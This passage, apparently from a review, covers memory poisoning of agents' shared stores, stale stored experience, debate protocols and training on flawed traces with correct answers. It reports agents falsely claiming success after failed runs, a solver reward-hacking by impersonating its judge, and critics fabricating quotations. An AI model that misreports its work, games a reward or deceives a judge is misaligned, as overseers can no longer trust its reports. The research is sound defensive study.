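The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in runs that never stored the text, so the last column is the product of the two before it. As in Ahn and Chang's experiment, the storage step filtered out little of the planted text. Mem0 was the exception, probably because it has a model extract individual facts and discard the rest. Graphiti's low retrieval rate is less reassuring. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the search returned only short facts about relationships, but the store still held the planted text word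 for word, and a different search could have found it.

When an agent acted on the planted text, the system could also save that new task, creating another entry with the same content. Depending on the system, 18 to 40 percent of the retrievals that contained planted text included a copy from a later session. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies.

### Outdated calls and unlucky failures

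A stored success can mislead an agent even without an attacker. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service without telling the agents. In one case, they renamed a calendar service's "attendees" field to "guests". The agent used the old name even though the current tool description listed the new one. The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored the event without participants, and the agent reported that it had scheduled the meeting.

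When the documentation did not fully explain the service, agents with no experience succeeded in 63 percent of tasks. Those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 23 percent. Experienced agents largely relied on their experience instead of checking, and at most 6 percent searched the documentation before making a change, whether their experience was current or outdated. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience failed in 348 runs but reported success in 347 of them.

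A stored approval limit could become outdated in the same way. Suppose the fact-gathering agent correctly records a limit of 10,000 euros and the company later lowers it to 8,000. The note was accurate when it was recorded, but agents that rely on it will release a 9,000-euro order without the approval it now needs.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, announcing the change hardly helped the agents. Having them read back the result after each change worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls. When the researchers wrote the earlier history themselves and included one checking step, most of the damage disappeared because the agents copied the check along with the call. A purchasing note that shows an agent opening the current policy may therefore be safer to reuse than one that gives only the figure.

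Agents can also record misleading lessons from chance failures. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a choice between two tools. In the log, one tool had succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. The better tool had failed by chance in the previous run, and a model had written a lesson about the failure. A new session of the same model, with the log still visible, chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant memory replaced the lesson.

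Most of the effect came from cases where the log contained no statement that failures were independent. In those cases, avoiding a tool that has just failed is not clearly a mistake. The rate fell to 3.1 percent when the writing model was told it could report that nothing needed to change and was given the same instruction after successes as after failures.

Nakayashiki also tested cases where the worse tool succeeded by luck, which are closer to a right answer from bad reasoning. Lessons from these cases had almost no measurable effect on the next choice. That is mildly reassuring, but the readers had the full log, while an agent that retrieves the 8,000-euro limit usually has only the note.

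An agent may not check the right entry even when the source is available. In Nakayashiki's *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents inherited a set of memories, one of which stated a limit that no longer applied, and could verify only a few of them. Most of the sixteen models left the outdated limit unchecked and followed it. Telling the models to start with memories that limit a possible action led them to check the right one. The outdated memory in that test was such a limit, so the instruction may not help with other kinds of outdated facts.

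### Repeated claims and independent evidence

In a shared store, different agents can repeat the same claim, a problem that a single agent's notes don't have. If five agents read the 8,000-euro limit and each mentions it in a new note, the store contains six statements of the limit, all from one source.

Suppose each source is right four times in five, and an agent initially considers a claim equally likely to be true or false. One report in favour makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second source that checked independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A source that copied the first would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. An agent that counts copies as separate reports therefore becomes more confident than the evidence supports.

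*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to study this. In each run, six agents spend six rounds reading invented source documents and proposing claims for a shared store. An admission rule determines which claims get in. The system logs every read and write, and because the researchers wrote the sources, they know which are copies. At the end, a separate agent called the consumer answers a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5.

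When the store held one false claim on the topic and no true one, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. Its instructions came close to requiring this, because they described the store as a memory of vetted beliefs and told the consumer to use nothing else, so it had no basis for doubt. The result is therefore weak evidence of how gullible the models are, but it shows that once a false claim is in such a store with no true claim to oppose it, nothing later in the process is likely to stop it.

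A competing true claim made a large difference. When there was one, the consumer gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 tests and both answers in another 29 percent. Claude mentioned the false answer in 16 percent of cases and Qwen in 60 percent. All these tests used one type of scenario, in which an official source later confirmed the truth. With three or more false claims against one true one, the consumer gave only the false answer in 42 percent of cases, but there were only 24 such cases.

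Agents often repeated claims. With a rule that admitted everything, Claude's agents proposed 8.3 claims per run when they could read the shared store and 2.2 when they could not. The number of false claims hardly changed, at about 0.5 per run, because the false claims came from the source documents. Li and colleagues did not test whether the extra agreement would lead a rule that counts supporters to admit more false claims.

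### What admission rules keep out and what they cost

Li and colleagues compared several ways of deciding what enters the store:

- The majority vote in these runs admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- The LLM judge is the same model as the agents. It reads the claim, its sources and the current store.
- The two-source rule treats nearly identical texts as one source and requires two separate sources.
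- The source-type rule admits a recent claim if it comes from a source labelled authoritative, such as an official register, and nothing contradicts it.

Each cell gives the percentage of false claims admitted, then the percentage of true claims rejected.

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 3.6 | 64.9 / 54.1 | 10.8 / 90.0 | 67.2 / 47.1 |
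| LLM judge | 100 / 0 | 98.8 / 2.5 | 32.5 / 67.7 | 47.3 / 56.5 |
| Two-source rule | 30.6 / 87.3 | 25.8 / 87.7 | 11.9 / 94.9 | 25.0 / 89.2 |
| Source-type rule | 16.1 / 51.9 | 14.5 / 53.7 | 13.7 / 86.7 | 12.0 / 65.2 |

The LLM judge and the majority vote barely separate true claims from false ones. They mostly vary in how many claims they admit, and where they reject more false claims, they also reject more true ones. The two-source rule does worse, rejecting a larger share of true claims than of false ones in every model. Many true facts have only one source, so the rule excludes them. A company's purchasing policy is one document, so this rule would keep out the correct limit too.

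The number of rejected claims can overstate the harm a rule does, because rejecting the tenth copy of a stored fact loses no information. The consumer's answers are a better measure. When every claim was admitted, the consumer gave false answers in 32 to 47 percent of runs, and it gave the right answer 65 to 77 percent of the time when the scenario contained one. With the source-type rule, it gave false answers in 6 to 9 percent of runs and still gave right answers 58 to 65 percent of the time. With the two-source rule, it gave false answers in 11 to 18 percent of runs and right answers in only 17 percent.

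Two published components did little on their own to stop false claims. Mem0 merges duplicate entries as it writes them, and in these tests it often merged a new false claim into an old one. A-MemGuard's consistency check rejected no false claims from Qwen or Claude, 1 percent from Gemma and 18 percent from Llama. It accepted claims that matched their cited sources, even when those sources were wrong.

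### When the source label is wrong

The source-type rule performed best because official sources in the main scenarios were usually right and carried the correct label. In scenarios where no source had an authoritative label, the rule admitted nothing and the consumer never gave the right answer.

Li and colleagues tested the label's effect directly by pairing a false claim with a reworded copy of itself. When both carried the label "web text", the source-type rule kept them out and the consumer never repeated the claim. When the researchers changed only the copy's label, marking it as a register document, the consumer repeated the claim in 70 percent of runs, even though the evidence was no better.

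The two-source rule kept out word-for-word copies, but when the copies were reworded, the consumer gave the false answer in 68 percent of runs. The researchers then gave the rule exact information about which texts were copies, which no real system would have. The rule then rejected all copies, reworded or not, including copies of true claims, but it still admitted 95 percent of false claims that two separate sources supported.

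These scenarios are fictional and each type of copy had only ten runs per model, so the percentages don't show how often such failures occur in companies. The same weakness could affect the purchasing system if someone filed last year's policy in the folder for current policies. The agent would then find an official document that is labeled as current but gives the wrong limit.

### From private notes to shared memory

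Many systems have private stores for individual agents as well as a shared one, and entries can move between them. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that success in one task is evidence that an entry is useful but does not justify using it more widely. For example, an 8,000-euro limit might be correct for one subsidiary and belong in the notes of the agent that handles its orders. If the system copies that entry to the memory of the whole group, it will be false for everyone else.

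*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that checks a memory entry when an agent writes it, when a search retrieves it, when the system promotes it from a private to a shared store, and when another agent is about to use it. Fixed rules calculate a risk score from 0 to 1 based on the entry's origin, its history of copying, its wording and the agent that produced it. The defence blocks retrieval at a score of 0.48 and promotion at 0.34. The threshold for promotion is lower because a promoted entry can reach every agent.

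To test whether the extra checks helped, Xiong and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used the same risk score but checked only at retrieval. Eight agents, three of them attackers, chose actions in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. With Gemma, the full system raised the share of tasks with enough correct outputs from 65.0 to 88.4 percent. It also reduced the share of honest agents' outputs that failed after the agent retrieved a planted entry, from 21.6 to 0.1 percent.

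In another experiment, on questions about long conversation histories, the researchers removed one check at a time. Removing the promotion check lowered task success the most, from 73.6 to 60.0 percent. Without any attack, the full system changed task success by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, so it did not generally make the agents less useful.

The protection was uneven. In a test of attacks through tools, Gemma agents with MAPLE-Guard still failed after retrieving a planted entry in 56.1 percent of outputs, compared with 32.3 percent with PIGuard, a filter that screens retrieved text for planted instructions. MAPLE-Guard also depends on correct information about who wrote an entry and where it came from, so it is vulnerable to the kind of false label that defeated the source-type rule.

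A more serious limitation for answer-preserving corruption is that MAPLE-Guard learns from outcomes. After each task, an evaluator with the reference answer reports success or failure, and the system updates every memory used in that task:

new usefulness = 0.8 × old usefulness + 0.2 × outcome

The outcome is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and entries with a higher value rank higher in later searches. When Xiong and colleagues removed the information about correct answers, task success on AppWorld fell from 88.4 to 67.7 percent. Much of the protection therefore depends on that information.

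This update would raise the value of the purchasing note despite its false limit. An entry that starts at zero reaches a value of 0.67 after five correct decisions, even if none of those orders could have exposed the error. Each correct decision also raises the system's trust in the entry. One wrong decision on a 9,000-euro order would lower the value to 0.34, but only if the evaluator knew the true limit. The risk score would not catch the error sooner, because none of its rules compares the figure with the purchasing policy.

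## What a debate transcript preserves and hides

Some systems have agents debate a question before anyone acts on the answer or stores it. If one agent has picked up the false 8,000-euro limit, another might notice. Whether it points out the error depends partly on the kind of debate, because the term refers to two quite different procedures.

In cooperative debate, several agents answer independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. After one or more rounds, the system takes the majority answer. Ahn and Chang's agents, which saved their discussions to a shared memory, worked this way. In adversarial debate, two sides argue before a human or model judge, and only one side can win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this version in *AI safety via debate* to help people supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check unaided.

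### Who gains from challenging a false premise

Suppose three agents debate the 12,400-euro order cooperatively. All three say it needs approval, but one gives the limit as 8,000 euros and another as 10,000. The system requires only a decision, and they agree on that, so they have little reason to settle which limit is correct.

An opponent in an adversarial debate wants to win, so its incentive to correct a flawed reason depends on what the judge rewards. The rules of Irving and colleagues allow both sides to give the same answer, and their sample instruction tells the judge to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Under that instruction, an opponent who agrees that the order needs approval could still win by pointing out that the limit is 10,000. If the judge rules only on whether the decision is right, the correction doesn't help the opponent win, even if the opponent argues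 that the order doesn't need approval, because 12,400 is above the true limit too.

### Why an opponent might expose the flaw

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each side's best strategy is to tell the truth and look for what the other side missed.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a billion and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in two, and they continue. After about 30 splits they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, not count all the primes.

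These rules would also penalize an error that leaves the final answer correct. If Alice gives the right total but counts five primes too many in one half and five too few in the other, Bob can challenge either half and win, because the judge rules on the disputed step rather than the total.

The transcript of such a game is short because it follows a single line of argument. At each split, Bob challenges one half and nobody examines the other, so an unchallenged premise may be one that nobody checked. The lack of a challenge is some evidence for the premise if the opponent was capable and would have gained by attacking it, but a reader of the stored transcript may not know whether either condition held.

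In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too long for the judge to work through. But the proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so the honest side might need an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) raise this objection in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

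### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they could not fix when they tried debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a few false steps that neither side can locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could only say that there must be an error somewhere.

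Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. The dishonest side claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value *X* and none above it. A standard test shows that the number has factors, so one of the two statements is false, but the honest side would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest side can also claim that the proof behind the test contains an error, while saying that it can't locate the error. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn that the proof is much easier to check than the factors are to find. For the physics questions they studied, they found no such way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

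Breaking the problem into smaller parts does not avoid this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation a person can judge may be too long for the AI to write out. The debate then has to follow one path through it, and the debaters may not know which path leads to the error.

If one step in a 200-step argument is false and the opponent can check ten at random, the chance of finding it is 5 percent. A true conclusion makes the task even harder, because an opponent who agrees with it, unlike one facing an obfuscated argument, doesn't know there is an error to look for.

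The opponent may also share the false premise. Using different models helps with errors that come from the models themselves. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had models look for mistakes in GPT-4's replies. They calculated that if a pair were right whenever either member was, it would make 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than its better member. But if both models read the 8,000-euro limit in the same stored note, neither has better information.

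Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may know an answer from experience and then have to construct a step-by-step argument that a layperson can follow. Even an honest debater's argument may therefore differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

### One round removes the disagreement

A checker can use disagreement between agents to decide where to look. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how disagreement changes during a cooperative debate. Seven models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, and a full set of tests determined the correct verdicts. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. Shu scored the verdicts but not the reasoning.

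The main results cover the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round. The panel was unanimous on 39.5 percent of them before the debate and on 95.2 percent after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and the panel was unanimous on all of them.

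The dissent lost on two-thirds of the errors would have been a weak warning, because the panel had also split on about 60 percent of all the programs. The panel was wrong about 9 percent of the time when it had split and about 7 percent when it had been unanimous. Close votes were a better warning. Across all 600 programs, the first-round majority was right on 65.3 percent of the 4–3 votes and 85.5 percent of the others.

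Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel before and after debate. The check ran a fifth of the tests on each program, and its result replaced one model's vote. A single vote can change the seven-model panel's decision only when the split is 4–3. Before the debate, replacing each model in turn changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better, though they involved only two programs. After one round of debate, the replacements changed no decisions.

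To find out what caused the agreement, Shu reran the first debate round with parts of it removed. These results are for the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version:

| What the models saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts, % |
|---|---|
| (First vote, before any of this) | 43.2 |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 |
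| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

Most of the agreement appeared when the models looked again on their own. Seeing the others' reasons added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of seeing their verdicts (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The verdicts did influence which way the models moved. When the models were shown random verdicts, 89.5 percent of the changes went towards the random majority. In the real debate, one model that had correctly found a bug dropped its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

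Shu dropped a program if even one model's reply was unreadable. This happened mostly on contested programs, so the 291 that remained were easier than average. One model caused most of the unreadable replies, but the pattern was the same without it. In a smaller test on maths problems, one round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8 to 97.2 percent.

### Following a wrong majority

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that cooperative debate can make answers worse. Three agents, running on various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, debated for two rounds. On common-sense questions, every combination did worse after debating than it would have by voting on its first answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent. Results on grade-school maths were mixed, and a group with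 one agent of each kind rose from 86.8 to 90.2 percent.

In Wynn and colleagues' debate experiments, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not help, and in many cases the number of harmful changes rose. The researchers conclude that agents adopt flawed reasoning from their peers, but the study scored only the agents' answers, not their reasoning. The models were also small, and much stronger ones are now available.

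In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave agents logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. The agents first proposed a complete solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise the role they had assigned to each. An agent whose initial view matched a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. An agent that had agreed with a wrong majority corrected itself in 34.4 percent of cases with the best model and 3.6 percent with the worst.

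Debate nevertheless helped a great deal overall, raising the share of puzzles that the group solved completely from 17 to 69 percent for four characters and from 3 to 36 percent for eight. Some of that gain may come from working through the characters one by one. None of the six controlled comparisons had agents do this without debate, and Shu's results show how much a second look can change without any discussion.

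Wu and colleagues scored the roles and final solutions against the known truth. For some debates, they also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90 percent of the time. For all but one model, agents that did not were right less than 55 percent of the time. Rating the arguments is closer to auditing the transcript, but the ratings come from a single model and the comparison still uses the final role to define success.

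### Objections that an instruction or a reward produces

Written disagreement is also an unreliable sign of doubt. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had models debate 50 opinion questions under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 percent of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10 to 19 percent under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons. The questions have no right answers, so Qian measured changes of position, not the correctness of arguments.

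That stability is compatible with Shu's result. Only about 12 percent of individual verdicts changed in Shu's first debate round, but one dissenter prevents unanimity, so a few changes can change whether the verdicts are unanimous.

Chen and colleagues scored individual claims as well as verdicts. On questions where two agents initially disagreed, an independent rater marked each claim in the transcript as supported or contradicted. Competitive debates, which assigned the agents opposite positions, had the largest share of contradicted claims, and the agents in them invented evidence and overstated their confidence. In consensus-seeking debates, the agents often repeated each other's arguments, and the way they settled a disagreement had little to do with which agent was right.

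In a third version, the agents were asked to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, and their quotations were checked word for word against the source. This version produced the largest share of supported claims and detected errors better than the consensus version, though only by 0.6 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale that gives extra weight to finding errors. To save effort, it skips the debate when the two agents' first answers agree, so two agents that reach the same correct answer through a false premise would never discuss that premise.

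### What an opponent adds for a weak judge

The evidence for adversarial debate has become stronger. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model propose a solution to a programming or visual logic problem and a second copy agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

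The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rounds after the critic's first message brought no further improvement.

In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss models and found that the judge did its own checking in 82 percent of those reached without a critic, but in only 31 percent of those from the full debate. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge less careful. With only five pairings, it is hard to say which of the two conditions matters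 more.

The main scores measure verdicts, and the separate review examines how judges behaved. Neither checks whether each argument was true. Critics could also agree with the proposer, so a critic that recognised a correct solution did not have to point out a false statement in the solution's explanation.

### Training a model against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training. In the ordinary method, a model solves maths problems and is rewarded when a weaker model judges its solutions favourably. The solver can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also learns to play a critic, whose reward is one minus the solver's.

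Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Among other things, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed roughly as accurate as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the answer key.

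Kenton and colleagues scored whether the final answer was correct and instructed the judge to do the same, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A judge that notices a false step still has to work out the answer itself, and should rule for the solver if the solver's answer is right.

The better the judge is at recognising right answers, the less reward a critic gets for exposing a false step behind one. A less accurate judge may reward the critic for pointing out the false step, but it may also reward the critic for inventing one. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often fabricated quotations from the solution. Even with the normal judge, it learned to object to correct solutions despite an instruction to confirm them. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

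### What to keep from a debate

Shu's second-look result has a practical consequence. A system has to save each agent's first answer before it asks any agent to answer again, even if the agents haven't yet seen one another's work. It should save the reasons too, because a unanimous vote can hide a disagreement about a premise. The first round on the 12,400-euro order might look like this:

| Agent | Decision | Limit | Source of the limit |
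|---|---|---|---|
| First | Needs approval | 8,000 euros | Stored note |
| Second | Needs approval | 10,000 euros | Purchasing policy |
| Third | Needs approval | 8,000 euros | Stored note |

The vote is 3–0, so an auditor who checks only split votes would skip this order. Comparing the limits reveals the conflict. After another round, the second agent might adopt the majority's figure, and a system that kept only the final answers would then record the wrong limit three times.

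The auditor also needs to know where each premise came from, and whether the agent that introduced it had already read the other agents' answers. Here, both statements of the 8,000-euro limit trace back to the same note.

The log should have a separate entry for each dropped objection. Suppose the second agent objects that the policy gives 10,000 euros, then votes with the others in the next round. The entry should record whether anyone answered the objection with evidence, whether the agent withdrew it and gave a reason, or whether the agent just stopped mentioning it. The log should also include the agents' instructions and the rule for winning, since either can lead agents to raise baseless objections.

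## What models learn from flawed traces with correct answers

If the purchasing system has stored the 8,000-euro limit in its memory, someone who notices the mistake can delete the entry. But developers also train models on stored traces. What a model learns from a trace is spread over billions of parameters, so there is no single entry to delete, and it can affect tasks that have little to do with the original one.

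Two common training methods select traces by their final answers. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate traces written by a teacher model, which is usually stronger. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### Copying every token

Distillation usually begins with a filter. For a question *x*, the teacher writes a trace *z* that ends in an answer *y*, and the developers apply one test:

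keep (*x*, *z*, *y*) only if *y* matches the answer key for *x*

The student then learns to predict the surviving traces one token at a time. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −[log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2) + … + log *p*(token *N*)]

Each *p* is the probability the student assigns to the next token of the teacher's text, given the question and the preceding tokens. The answer key is used only to select traces for training, so false statements in a selected trace count as much as true ones.

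Suppose developers train a purchasing agent on this trace: "The limit is 8,000 euros. 12,400 is above 8,000. The order needs approval." The limit is wrong, but the trace passes because the answer is right, and the agent becomes more likely to write "8,000" after "The limit is". In a longer trace, with 300 tokens of reasoning and 5 of answer, the answer supplies less than 2 percent of the terms in the loss, so it has little effect. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) offset this imbalance in *Beyond the Answer* with an extra loss term for the answer, but that cannot by itself correct a false step.

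The standard loss also gives more weight to tokens to which the student assigns a low probability. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a loss that adds up −*p* instead of −log *p*. The standard loss makes the update for each token 1/*p* times as large, so the update for a token with a probability of 1 percent is a hundred times as large. A false figure that the student would not have written itself is one such token. The alternative loss gave better results on short, simple traces, but after training on long ones, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.0 percent on mathematics with it and 46.4 percent with the standard loss.

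### Rewarding the whole attempt

Reinforcement learning on outcomes replaces the filter with a reward. In the notation of *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), slightly simplified, it is:

*R* = 1 if Verify(key, answer) is true, and 0 otherwise

The model makes several attempts at a question, and each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

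(*R* − *b*) × [∇log *p*(token 1) + … + ∇log *p*(token *N*)]

The symbol ∇ marks the direction to move the parameters to make a token more likely. The baseline *b* is usually the average reward of all attempts at that question. Some methods also rescale *R* − *b*, but every token in the attempt still gets the same multiplier. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a reward is hard to cheat if the verifier is reliable, but doesn't directly show which steps were useful.

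Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the 12,400-euro order, recalling the limit instead of looking it up, and correctly sends the order for approval in six of them, so the baseline is 0.75. In one attempt, the model states a limit of 8,000 euros but still gets the right answer. That attempt has a multiplier of +0.25, so the update makes "8,000" more likely, along with the rest of the attempt's text. In another, the model states the correct limit of 10,000 euros but makes a mistake in the comparison and releases the order. The multiplier is −0.75, so the update makes "10,000" less likely.

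These are the effects of single attempts. Averaged over many attempts, training favours a step only if attempts that contain it succeed more often than attempts that don't. Both limits give the right decision on the 12,400-euro order, so if the model otherwise reasons equally well with either, training on average neither teaches the false limit nor removes it. The model drifts towards one limit or the other at random. Distillation is worse in this respect because it teaches whichever figure the teacher wrote.

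A model earns more by using the true limit only on orders between 8,000 and 10,000 euros. If these orders make up a share *p* of the training tasks, a model that always uses the false limit earns an average reward of 1 − *p*, and one that uses the true limit earns 1. If *p* is 1%, correcting the limit raises the average reward by 0.01.

Two errors that cancel each other out are harder to remove. Suppose a model wrongly records a limit of 10,000 euros before tax as 12,000 euros, then compares it with prices including tax. It earns the full reward on every order taxed at 20 percent. If it corrects only the limit, it will hold up an order for 9,500 euros before tax (11,400 with tax) and lose the reward, so training discourages correcting one error without the other.

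*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right option on a physics question about two pairs of magnets, despite a mistake in its reasoning. It claimed that the magnets in the first pair attract each other, although the picture shows their south poles facing. Rewarding only the answer would have reinforced the mistake. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical model, lists the same problem as a significant limitation.

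### Steps that the reward does not reach

An outcome reward can influence a reasoning step only through the answer, so if the model doesn't use what it writes to reach the answer, the reward can't influence the text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using Qwen2.5-3B and 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks.

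To measure causal importance, they cut off the trace at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. A score near zero means the trace made almost no difference. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini work it out from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. A trace is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

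Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. In one matrix-rearrangement task, the model's answers improved while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. In tasks where both measures ended up low, a model that answered without a trace learned about as well.

On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first trained the model on 64 traces per task from a stronger model, without the answers. After reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also worked and did not reduce accuracy.

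Neither measure tests whether a step is true. The 8,000-euro trace would probably score well on both, because the model uses the limit and any reader can derive the decision from it. Rewarding true or valid steps requires checking them. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic problems, where each inference can be verified, and reports average improvements of 6.39 and 5.00 percent over strong baselines for two model families. In less formal fields, developers can use process reward models, which score each step but also make mistakes.

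### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of answer-filtered distillation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two traces for each of 10,178 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The student, Qwen3-8B, trained on the traces that ended in the correct option. The researchers tested the student on 1,273 new questions before and after training.

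To audit the reasoning, they split one trace per question into steps and gave each step to an LLM judge, Kimi-K2.6, without the rest of the trace. They also gave the judge the question, the options and the correct answer, and told it to ignore tone and confidence and label the step correct, erroneous or uncertain on its facts alone. The percentages of flagged steps leave out the uncertain ones.

| Percent | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
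|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, single attempt | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Right answers, majority of 64 attempts | 74.7 | 84.1 | – |
| Flagged steps, all questions | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Flagged steps, 784 questions both students got right | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Flagged steps, first clinical expert | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Flagged steps, second clinical expert | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

The training succeeded by the usual measures, and the student's confidence matched its accuracy better than before. Yet half of its steps now contained a factual error, and the error rate was still higher than before training when only traces with right answers were compared. A developer who kept only the student's traces with right answers and trained a third model on them would pass on more errors than if the student had never been trained.

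In one example, both versions of the student chose the correct option and explained why another option was wrong, but the trained version confused the kidneys' ability to dilute urine with their ability to concentrate it. The judge and both experts flagged that step.

A step counts as erroneous if any claim in it is false, so the table does not show that half of all claims were false. The error rate rose partly because the trained student wrote fewer steps per trace, 7.0 instead of 8.8, but the number of flagged steps also rose, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

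### How far to trust the judge

When a judge sees each step in isolation, a persuasive overall story can't sway it. But a step can be true and still not follow from the one before it, and a judge that doesn't see the earlier step will miss that. The audit therefore measures false premises much better than invalid inferences.

A different risk is that a judge given the correct answer may mark a step as wrong merely for considering another diagnosis. When Jiang and colleagues withheld the answer on 500 questions, the share of flagged steps still rose, from 28.8 to 46.2 percent. But the test cast doubt on the most striking detail of the original audit, that errors in steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis had doubled, from 31.1 to 61.8 percent. Without the answer, they rose from 33.2 to 43.3 percent, which could be due to chance.

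The researchers also had a model rewrite each student's steps in the other's style, and the gap remained. Labels from two smaller judges showed a gap in the same direction. However, these judges left more than half of the steps unlabeled and their labels matched only moderately, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

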